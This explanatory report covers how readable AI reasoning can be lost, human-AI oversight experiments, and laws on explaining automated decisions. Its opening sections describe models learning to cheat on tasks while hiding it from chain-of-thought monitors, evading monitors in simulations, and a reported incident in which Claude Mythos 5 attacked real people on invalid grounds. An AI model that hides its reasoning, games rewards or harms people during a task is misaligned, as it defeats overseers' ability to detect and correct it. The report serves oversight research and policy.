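The position paper calls readable reasoning a fragile opportunity, because it depends on how developers currently build models. The most obvious way to damage it is to grade the text. A developer that finds plans to cheat in a model's chain of thought will be tempted to penalize them. Here is what an invented reward scheme does to a model that can earn more by cheating on a task than by solving it:

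| What the model does | Reward for the result | Penalty for the text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the task honestly | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Cheats and writes that it is cheating | 10 | −5 | 5 |
| Cheats and doesn't write about it | 10 | 0 | 10 |

With the penalty, honest work gets more reward than open cheating, but cheating without writing about it gets the most. Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that penalizing bad reasoning text can teach a model to hide the reasoning while behaving as badly as before, so that the monitor no longer detects the misconduct. It is better to fix the task so that cheating no longer gets a reward of 10, although this has a subtler version of the same problem. If a developer keeps using the chain of thought to find and repair such flaws, the remaining flaws will be the ones that models exploit without writing about them.

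Training can also shape the written reasoning indirectly. The same parameters produce the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give pleasing answers may make its reasoning more pleasing too. People who rate answers may also be influenced by reasoning they can see. Rewarding only the final result carries a different risk, because nothing then rewards the model for keeping its reasoning readable. Earlier experiments found that language models trained this way can drift away from legible English.

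Changes to the network itself can remove a model's need to write out its reasoning. Some newer designs run the same layers several times before producing a word. If Qwen's 28 layers ran four times, the model could do all 100 steps of the imaginary task without writing anything. An unusual design doesn't always make a model harder to monitor, as DiffusionGemma shows, so developers have to measure each one.

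Developers may sometimes have good reason to train the reasoning text. Korbak and colleagues find it plausible, though far from clear, that correcting a model's reasoning directly could make the model considerably safer, and they would accept a small loss of monitorability in exchange for a dramatic improvement in behavior. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also qualifies its advice. Its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) says it is preferable, all else equal, not to train chains of thought to "look nice".

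### What models can now do without writing

In July 2025, the case for relying on models' written reasoning rested largely on what they could not do without it. Models can now do much more without it. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's December trend study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes.

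*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested the model on a broader set of tasks and got a similar but much less certain result. It estimates how long a task, measured in human working time, Astra can complete 50% of the time without a chain of thought. The answer is probably 15 to 40 minutes, within a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. Astra did almost too well for the test to measure its limit. When the researchers left out the question sets on which its performance no longer varied, the estimate fell to 9.2 minutes, which they consider probably too low.

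Even the low figure is ahead of the same researchers' forecast. Using data up to April 2026, they had expected models to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade. Ward, Gould and Woodruff found in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the time horizon had doubled roughly every year. At that pace, going from 6 minutes to 40 would take about two years and nine months.

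The time a person needs to solve a problem is only a rough guide to how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. A student may need 40 minutes to find a trick that the model recognizes at once, so the problem might require few sequential steps. Skill at mathematics may also not carry over to planning a data theft that lasts several days. Still, the argument that dangerous plans must appear in the written reasoning applies only to plans too long for the model to work out internally, and fewer plans are now that long.

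### Control over the text

A model that has to write out its reasoning can still choose what to include. In March 2026 there was little evidence that models could do this well. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tested 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning text, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain keywords. Success rates ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often wrote that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning improved their control only slightly.

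Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. According to The Stack, an independent AISI review included in the model's documentation also found Astra's reasoning more opaque than that of earlier models.

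AISI's December results extend this to other recent models, which are better than their predecessors at leaving out content when told to. They still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words, 凤凰网科技 reports. AISI gave the models explicit instructions, so the tests measure whether models can leave content out, and it gave no figures for how often they do so in ordinary use. Recent models are also better at evading monitors in AISI's simulations.

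The causes are only partly clear. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) traced the two abilities to different stages of development at OpenAI. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training could solve more problems without writing, and some changes to the network had the same effect. Reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models earn rewards, could increase control over the text, as could training on text that other models had written. The March study had found the reverse in one small model, whose control fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. The effect therefore seems to depend on the details of the training, so a developer can't assume that a method that was safe for one model will be safe for the next. Neither ability is the same as monitorability, but Pachocki and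 colleagues expect the chain of thought to become a poorer guide as models grow more capable.

### Reasons that don't justify the act

A chain of thought can also describe a harmful act openly and give a bad reason for it. In AISI's July 2026 incident, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people through software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues later recreated the situation in simulations and read the model's reasoning (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, October 2026). It often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people who were part of the test.

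Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The attacks therefore apparently did not depend on the mistaken belief it had given as its reason. However, the model may treat the same facts differently during a task than when someone asks about them, in which case the text might accurately record very poor reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other developers, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

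An overseer faces the same difficulty under both interpretations. A monitor that accepted the text would conclude that the model was playing along with a harmless exercise. The researchers advise evaluators to count harmful acts in simulations as important evidence against a model, even if the model calls the situation a simulation in its reasoning. A monitor could go further and treat an argument that the victims aren't real as itself a warning sign.

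### An explanation that developers can lose

Developers have not needed a law to make models reason in text, because doing so makes the models more capable. A regulator has to consider what happens when a design that writes less becomes more capable or cheaper to run. Astra is an early example. Fortune (2026) described reports that the model used recurrent depth, which runs layers repeatedly and moves some reasoning out of the text. OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited its use. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary from September 2026, accepts that Astra uses only a small amount of recurrent depth, but warns of a race to the bottom between developers and supports rules to prevent it if necessary.

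OpenAI also told Mills (*AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026) that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models but that this was not intentional. If so, a rule against deliberately hiding a model's reasoning would not have covered the change, and only measurement would have revealed it. In May, AISI had identified more than twenty ways oversight could weaken and warned that some losses could go unnoticed because nobody routinely tracks the relevant properties. The experts it interviewed disagreed about whether models that reason internally will replace those that reason in text.

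Korbak and colleagues asked developers to publish monitorability results and to consider them when training and releasing models. For example, if monitorability drops during training, a developer could go back to an earlier version of the model. A developer that adopts a design without readable reasoning could explain the decision in the system card. Constantin (2026) writes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the EU's code of practice turns such reporting into a filing to the EU's AI Office. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was one of Korbak's co-authors. Since GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI has reported its models' control over their reasoning. It has also committed not to train directly on the reasoning text of its leading models, though competitors are free not to make the same commitment.

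Legal scholars have begun to argue that greater capability should not mean less scrutiny (Winter, 2026, *Suspicious Minds*). *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Delaney, Guest and Araujo) examines how governments could keep reasoning readable. A rule could address some causes of the decline in monitorability more easily than others. Developers choose whether to penalize reasoning text and whether to run layers repeatedly, and an inspector with access to training records could check both. But part of the decline comes from models getting better at predicting text, and a strict minimum for monitorability might eventually limit how capable a model could be.

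A rule requiring developers to show users every chain of thought could also make the text less reliable as an explanation. More people could spot and report problems, but each embarrassing sentence would give developers a reason to train the model to write reasoning that looks safe. Korbak and colleagues saw this conflict and made no recommendation on publication. Giving auditors the unedited text in confidence would put less of this pressure on developers, provided the auditors did not punish them for what it contained.

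## Testing whether explanations help people oversee a model

An auditor who reads a model's reasoning, or a doctor who looks at a heatmap, can still make the wrong decision. To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers give people model outputs, some right and some wrong, and show the explanation to only some of the participants. If the explanation helps, the people who see it accept more of the right outputs and reject more of the wrong ones than those who don't.

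### Why accuracy and satisfaction can mislead

A test has to report both figures, because overall accuracy can rise while oversight gets worse. Suppose reviewers judge 100 yes-or-no outputs, 80 of them right:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 80) | 68 | 72 |
| Wrong outputs rejected (of 20) | 10 | 8 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 78 | 80 |

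With the explanation, the reviewers make two more correct decisions but catch two fewer mistakes. They have become more willing to agree with a model that is usually right. They could have scored 80 by accepting everything without reading it.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) looked at earlier studies in which explanations had improved people's decisions and found that the AI alone would have done even better. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with the AI's help 75%, and the AI alone 87%. Other studies leave out wrong outputs altogether. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so it can't show whether people would have rejected bad advice.

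Satisfaction and trust are worse measures than the accuracy of people's decisions. In one of Bansal and colleagues' experiments, 70% of the participants who saw explanations prepared by experts rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only how confident the AI was, but the two groups' decisions were equally accurate. Higher trust can even be a bad sign, since an explanation that makes people trust a wrong output does harm. Researchers still rely on such ratings. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, gives its highest rating for method to a study of 118 people in which counterfactual explanations scored highest on understanding, trust and satisfaction. Those results don't show whether hospital staff would catch a mistake.

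### Understanding a model and still missing its mistakes

People can understand a model better and still correct its mistakes less. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 1,250 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments, most of them with a model's help. Everyone who had the model saw the same predictions, but some also saw its formula. The shorter version of the formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. One apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the model priced it much too high.

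Participants who saw the short formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. But for the odd apartment, people who could see a formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who saw only the prediction. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and lower prices, had the same result. The researchers suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the strange layout.

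A readable model may help a developer or auditor find a fault and still not help an operator notice it in a particular case. The doctors in the pneumonia case found a dangerous rule because they could read the model and were examining it as a whole, while the participants here were pricing one apartment after another. The researchers themselves designed the odd apartment by reading the formula and noticing how much bathrooms raised its estimates.

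Bansal and colleagues tested simpler explanations on 1,626 people recruited online. In two of the three tasks, participants judged whether a review of a beer or a book was positive, and the AI highlighted the words behind its answer. In the third, they answered questions from a law school admission test, and the AI's explanations were short written arguments. The AI was about as accurate as the participants, so blindly accepting its answers was not the best strategy. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, and people who also saw highlighted words reached 88%.

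On the beer reviews and the law questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which the averages don't show. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could recognize the AI's mistakes there without help. A confidence score is much easier to provide than an explanation, so a firm that wants credit for its explanations should have to show that they work better than a score.

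### Professionals and a biased model

Online participants have little at stake and no training in the task. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time.

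Each clinician then saw three cases with a standard model and three with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the parts of the X-ray that the model had used:

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 |

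The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The model's heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. Although the heatmaps showed the fault, some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. Jabbour said clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating.

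The researchers estimated that the heatmaps raised clinicians' accuracy with the biased model by 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the experiment can't distinguish a modest benefit from none. Even a benefit of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI. In a passage quoted by McKnight's Senior Living, the researchers wrote that clinicians "may not be able to serve as a backstop against flawed AI". The cases were written descriptions, and clinicians treating real patients might be more careful or have less time.

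More recent evidence from professionals is mixed and mostly weak. The 2026 review of medical imaging rated only eight of its studies, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI's prediction, and finally with a heatmap as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heatmap, but the second increase could have been due to chance. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (2025) found more encouraging results among members of the public reading radiology reports. When both they and the AI had been wrong, seeing the AI's explanation led some of them to the right answer, perhaps because it made them think again.

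### The cost of checking

Explanations can reduce overreliance if they make mistakes easy to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

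On small and medium mazes, showing the route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. On the largest mazes, 50 by 50 squares, people accepted wrong answers less often when they saw the route, because following a line is much less work than solving a maze that large. Giving the same route as written directions ("left, up, right") was no better than giving no explanation. In a small follow-up, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

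This is good evidence that people respond to the effort involved, but a maze is an unusually favorable case. A route to the exit proves the answer, and anyone can check it without knowing anything about the AI. The explanation of a loan refusal identifies what lowered the applicant's score but doesn't prove that she would fail to repay. To judge that, a reviewer would have to go through her whole file. The maze explanations also always exposed the AI's mistake, which a real model's explanations often won't.

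AI agents can sometimes give explanations that are nearly as easy to check as a route through a maze. If an agent wants to delete files that it describes as old backups, it could attach a list showing when someone last opened each one. An engineer could check the list against the server's records in a minute. Reading several paragraphs about why backups are safe to delete would take longer and provide weaker evidence.

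Time pressure probably makes overreliance worse in the same way, although none of the five studies varied the time available. A reviewer who must decide 100 cases in eight hours has less than five minutes for each. If a proper check takes ten minutes, she can check at most 48 and has to accept or reject the rest after a quick look. An explanation that cut the check to four minutes would let her check all 100, even if it gave no new information.

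### Automation bias and fluent explanations

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of looking for other evidence. In the apartment experiments, people who had a model overpriced the odd apartment compared with people who had none, probably because the model's figure pulled their estimates toward it. In Bansal and colleagues' study, which called the AI Marvin, 13% of the participants whose comments the researchers analyzed said they went with its answer when they couldn't decide. "If Marvin was above 85% confidence, I took his word for it," one wrote. This is a reasonable way to save effort, but people who do it accept every mistake that the AI makes confidently.

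An accurate model can make the bias worse. If 95% of its outputs are right, a reviewer has to check 20 of them, on average, to find one mistake. After a few weeks of finding few mistakes, she may well stop looking for them.

People may also accept an explanation because it reads well. Bansal and colleagues cite psychological research in which listeners agreed with an explanation even when it was wrong, and their results on the law questions fit that pattern. Language models write fluent arguments for almost anything, and in the hint experiments they sometimes argued for answers they had apparently chosen for another reason. But adding text doesn't always increase trust. The written maze directions were tedious to follow, and people who saw them accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw no explanation.

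### The average over many experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23. Whether the AI provided an explanation made no significant difference to either result.

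Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered more. When people were better, the two together did better than either alone. When the AI was better, adding people made its results worse. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and an AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 69%. If this holds generally, human review of single outputs will become less useful as models overtake their reviewers, unless the reviewers have information that the model lacks.

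Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, applied similar methods to generative AI, which includes language models, and had covered 420 papers by October. They found the same overall pattern, but this time experiments in which the AI gave an explanation showed larger improvements over people working alone. This is the most favorable result for explanations in this literature, but the evidence is weak. The experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways, and the researchers tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests. An improvement over people working alone could also come from people agreeing more often with a good model, as in the invented example of 100 outputs.

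*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason the older experiments were discouraging. It reanalyzed the 74 papers behind the 2024 study and found that most participants got no feedback on whether their decisions had been right. When people received explanations without feedback, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When people received explanations and feedback, the pair tended to do better (g = 0.3), although the uncertainty range included zero. Only ten of the papers gave any feedback, and none assigned it at random, so feedback may not be the cause of the difference.

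### Remedies and their results

Giving reviewers feedback is hard in many of the jobs a mandate would cover. For example, a lender never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. An employer could instead mix past cases with known answers into reviewers' work and tell them afterward how they did.

Another remedy is to have reviewers decide before they see the model's output. In a third experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 1,000 people priced all the apartments before they learned that there was a model, and could then revise their estimates. This time, people who saw the formula were no better or worse at correcting the inflated prices than people who didn't, so deciding first seems to have removed the harm done by showing the formula. But this approach requires reviewers to do the whole job themselves, and many firms bought the model to avoid that work.

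In a fourth experiment, with 800 people, some participants saw a warning in red that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the model more than participants who saw no warning, and the formula no longer made a clear difference. Because the researchers assigned the warning at random, this is stronger evidence than the comparison between separate experiments. Software can easily flag unusual cases, but this would not have helped much against the biased pneumonia model, because 80-year-old hospital patients are not unusual.

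Some designs slow people down, for example by making them wait before they see the AI's explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which such designs made people accept fewer wrong outputs, but also fewer correct ones. Participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, which is one more reason not to judge explanations by how satisfied people are with them.

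Bansal and colleagues adapted the explanation to the AI's confidence. When that confidence was low, the explanation also gave reasons for the next most likely answer. People then agreed with the AI less often, as intended, but their final decisions were no more accurate.

In the maze study, people also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. Employers can also make people more likely to accept wrong answers, as former NaviHealth employees described. Another option is for a firm to divide a task between people and AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, experiments that did this had better results, though this finding is as tentative as the one about explanations.

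### A test that a regulator could demand

A regulator could require a firm to test its explanations on the people who will use them, with their normal caseload and deadlines. The firm would randomly assign reviewers to see the model's output and confidence either with or without the explanation. Independent experts would decide beforehand which outputs were wrong. These should include outputs affected by systematic faults like the age bias, as well as scattered errors.

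A third group could receive scrambled explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) did this on a small scale. In ten cases, the researchers randomly shuffled the reasons shown with the AI's recommended dose, without telling the clinicians. If reviewers do as well with scrambled explanations as with real ones, the content of the explanations isn't helping them.

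The number of wrong outputs in the test decides what it can detect. Suppose reviewers catch 40% of errors without the explanation, and the regulator wants to know whether the explanation raises this to 50%. By convention, a test should have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of that size (its power) and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of wrong decisions needed in each group is then

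n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 385

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting a smaller improvement requires a much larger test. For a rise from 40% to 45%, each group would need about 1,530 wrong decisions.

The formula assumes that every decision is independent, which is true only if each reviewer judges one wrong output. In practice, some reviewers are more suspicious than others, so ten decisions by one person contain less information than ten decisions by ten people. The usual correction multiplies n by

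1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of wrong outputs each reviewer judges, and ρ measures how alike one person's decisions are, from 0 (no more alike than those of different people) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.1, an invented but plausible value, the test needs:

| Wrong outputs per reviewer | Wrong decisions per group | Reviewers per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 385 | 385 |
| 10 | 732 | 74 |
| 40 | 1,887 | 48 |

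Having each reviewer judge 40 wrong outputs instead of 10 reduces the number of reviewers needed by only about a third. The Hospitalist reports that the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study made three assessments per case, so those who finished made nine with the biased model. That comes to about 2,000 assessments in each group, and the confidence interval was still ten points wide. The outputs also need to vary, because if everyone judges the same ten mistakes, the test mostly measures how people handle those ten.

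A model that is wrong 5% of the time would have to produce 7,700 outputs to yield 385 errors. The firm can shorten the test by adding known errors, as the maze study did when it made one suggestion in five wrong. But reviewers who see many errors may become more suspicious than they would be at work, so the share of errors should be the same in every group and not far above the model's real error rate.

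The test must also show that explanations don't lead reviewers to reverse more correct decisions, which takes more data. In the earlier example of 10,000 decisions, a rise in wrongful reversals from 1% to just over 1.5% was enough to cancel the benefit of catching more errors. Detecting a rise that small takes about 7,750 correct decisions per group, even before correcting for repeated judgments. A firm could collect these during normal work by giving the explanation to a random half of its reviewers. The experts would then need to examine only the reversals, perhaps 300 per group, because every wrongful reversal is among them.

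The firm should register its plan before the test starts. If it tried five useless explanation methods and reported only the best, it would have roughly a 12% chance of finding a "significant" improvement by luck. Even a test of the recommended size misses a real ten-point improvement one time in five, so the regulator should ask for the confidence interval as well as the verdict. After a failed test, an interval from −1 to 12 points would justify a larger test, while one from −2 to 2 would show that the explanation makes little difference to the reviewers' decisions.

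## What the law owes a person who is judged by a model

An applicant who is refused a loan can't demand tests of the lender's reviewers, as regulators can, so she has to rely on what the law entitles her to know about her own case. American lenders have had to give refused applicants specific reasons since the 1970s. In Europe, lawyers argued for almost nine years over whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation, until the EU's highest court ruled in 2025 that it did. Colorado is about to extend a similar duty to hiring, housing and several other areas.

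### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles anyone a lender turns down to a statement of the specific reasons. The lender must include the reasons in its refusal or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the statement to give the principal reasons, and it isn't enough to say that she fell short of the lender's internal standards or required score. The duty also applies when a loan officer makes the decision, so a lender can't avoid it by putting a person between the model and the applicant.

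Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives must be factors that its scoring model actually scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal one because it looks odd. The commentary's example is the age of the applicant's car. But the lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against her. It can write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short.

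The commentary also describes two acceptable ways to pick the reasons. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below the average of people who barely passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Here are both comparisons for the applicant who scored 533 in the invented loan model, with invented averages and without the 20-point penalty:

| Points from | Applicant | Average of those who barely passed | Average of all applicants |
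|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +8 | −8 | +24 |
| Missed payments | −40 | −4 | −8 |
| Debt ratio | −15 | −8 | −4 |

The missed payment is the main reason either way. When the lender compares her with people who barely passed, her income is not a reason, because it earned her 16 points more than theirs earned them. When the lender compares her with all applicants, her income is the second most important reason, ahead of her debts. If the lender counts the whole 20-point penalty against the debt ratio, debt becomes the second most important reason in both comparisons. The commentary doesn't say how to divide such a penalty, so two careful lenders with the same model could send her different reasons.

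### The withdrawn circulars

In a May 2022 circular on complex algorithms, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau concluded that a lender may not use a model if its complexity prevents the lender from giving specific and accurate reasons for its decisions. The bureau also said that a lender relying on post hoc explanations, which only approximate a model, must be able to check the approximation. It warned that this might be impossible for models that are hard to interpret.

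A second circular, in September 2023, concerned the sample form in Regulation B, which lists common reasons for refusal. Under the circular, lenders could not simply tick the closest reason if the real one was different or more specific. For example, a bank that lowered a customer's credit limit because of what she bought would probably have to say more than "purchasing history".

The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents on May 12, 2025, including both circulars. This did not change what lenders owe applicants, since the circulars only interpreted existing law. The act, Regulation B and the commentary still require lenders to give the actual principal reasons. Applicants can still sue for their losses, and for punitive damages of up to $10,000 in an individual case. The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires lenders that rely on a credit score to disclose the score and the main factors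 behind it.

The bureau no longer says plainly that using an unexplainable model can itself break the law. A lender might now argue that reasons from SHAP match the model closely enough. Regulation B sets no standard for how close the match must be, so courts would have to decide case by case, probably with expert witnesses on both sides.

### The dispute over the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. A company may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, the law authorizes them or the person has consented. The person can generally still give her side, contest the decision and demand that a human get involved. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" appears only in Recital 71, one of the introductory paragraphs that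 help courts interpret the law but are not themselves binding.

Goodman and Flaxman wrote in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (2016) that the law would in effect create such a right. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). They pointed out that lawmakers had considered putting the explanation in the binding text but left it in the recital. Articles 13 and 14 also use the same phrase about "logic" for notices that companies send when they collect data, before there is any decision to explain, so on this reading the phrase covers only a general description of the system.

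Selbst and Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that people can use Article 15 after a decision, and that information is meaningful only if it helps them exercise their other rights. They also doubted that explaining the system could be separated from explaining the decision. Someone who fully understands how a deterministic model works, and knows her own data, can often work out why it refused her.

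That last argument holds for a short formula but not for a neural network. The dispute mattered to the loan applicant because a general description might tell her only that the lender considers income, missed payments and debts. She could have guessed that, and it would give her nothing to contest.

### SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet

The Court of Justice of the European Union first had to settle who makes an automated decision. A German bank refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave the applicant a poor score. SCHUFA told the applicant their score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the weights secret. It argued that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision.

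On December 7, 2023, the court rejected SCHUFA's argument and held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company could be made to explain much, because the agency wouldn't count as the decision-maker and the bank doesn't know the logic behind the score. The court left it to German judges to determine whether the bank had relied on the score that heavily. One way to tell is to count how often a bank departs from the scores it buys.

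In the other case, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The information Dun & Bradstreet disclosed suggested that the customer's credit was good, which did not fit the refusal. An Austrian court ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind its assessment, but the authority responsible for enforcing the order thought the firm had already disclosed enough.

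The Court of Justice decided the case on February 27, 2025. It held that Article 15 gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data to reach a particular result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies the duty, because most people could not understand them. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

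Under that suggestion, the loan applicant might learn that she would have scored 593, and passed, without the missed payment. She could then check the missed payment against her own records. But the court did not require counterfactuals or say how many a company should give. A lender that gave only the counterfactual about income would not tell her about the missed payment, which may be recorded in error.

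The court also ruled that if a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. National law can't automatically exclude trade secrets from the right, as Austria's had tended to do. This matters most for opaque models, because a judge who sees the details can find out whether the company is protecting a secret or has no explanation to give.

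### Consumer credit and Article 86

The EU now has a more specific rule for consumer loans, Article 18(8) of the new Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from November 20, 2026, through each country's national law. It entitles borrowers to a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment of their creditworthiness, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also state their own view and ask for a review. Górski points out that the rule applies whenever the assessment involved automated processing, so the borrower doesn't have to show that the bank drew strongly on a score.

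Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that a deployer makes on the basis of output from a high-risk system, in areas such as hiring, education and public benefits. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The article excludes systems that run critical infrastructure. It also doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right, and Górski concludes that it therefore doesn't cover credit scoring. The article matters more for a job applicant whom a manager rejected with the help of a ranking, because the GDPR might not cover her.

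Taken literally, the AI Act already gives people the right in Article 86. The Act applies in general from August 2, 2026. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, to December 2, 2027 for the systems that Article 86 covers and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. But those duties are in Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, among the remedies.

Until December 2, 2027, a deployer could reply that no system counts as high-risk yet, because the rule classifying systems as high-risk is itself in Chapter III. The text partly supports both readings. Someone who wants an explanation now has good reason to ask under Article 86, but would be wise to cite the GDPR as well.

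### Colorado's new statute

Colorado passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new act drops the duties to assess and manage the risk of discrimination and relies on notices and individual rights. It applies from January 1, 2027, to automated tools that "materially influence" decisions about jobs, housing, education, lending, insurance, health care and public benefits. xAI sued over the earlier law and could still try to delay the new one. Before the new act passed, the court in that case barred the attorney general from enforcing the earlier law or any replacement until it ruled on xAI's request for an injunction.

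According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), anyone who suffers an adverse outcome must receive, within 30 days, a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's role in it. They can also correct wrong data and ask for human review. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the decision and enough information to understand the main factors behind the output, and must not simply defer to it. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the deployer has to offer this review only as far as is commercially reasonable.

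The attorney general's draft rules set out the duty to give reasons most clearly. The August version of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) requires a notice that gives the principal reasons specifically. Following Regulation B, it doesn't accept a reference to internal standards as enough. If a reason is a score, the notice must give the number and the data behind it. For example, a tenant who must pay a double deposit would learn that she scored 82 out of 100 for likely property damage because of her rental history and credit score. If a single fact led to automatic refusal, the notice must name it.

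A deployer that can't accurately explain the principal reasons does not comply. The federal bureau said something similar in its withdrawn circular, but this rule is binding and covers many more kinds of decision. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) advises employers that a tool will be unusable in Colorado if its vendor can't supply the reasons behind an individual output.

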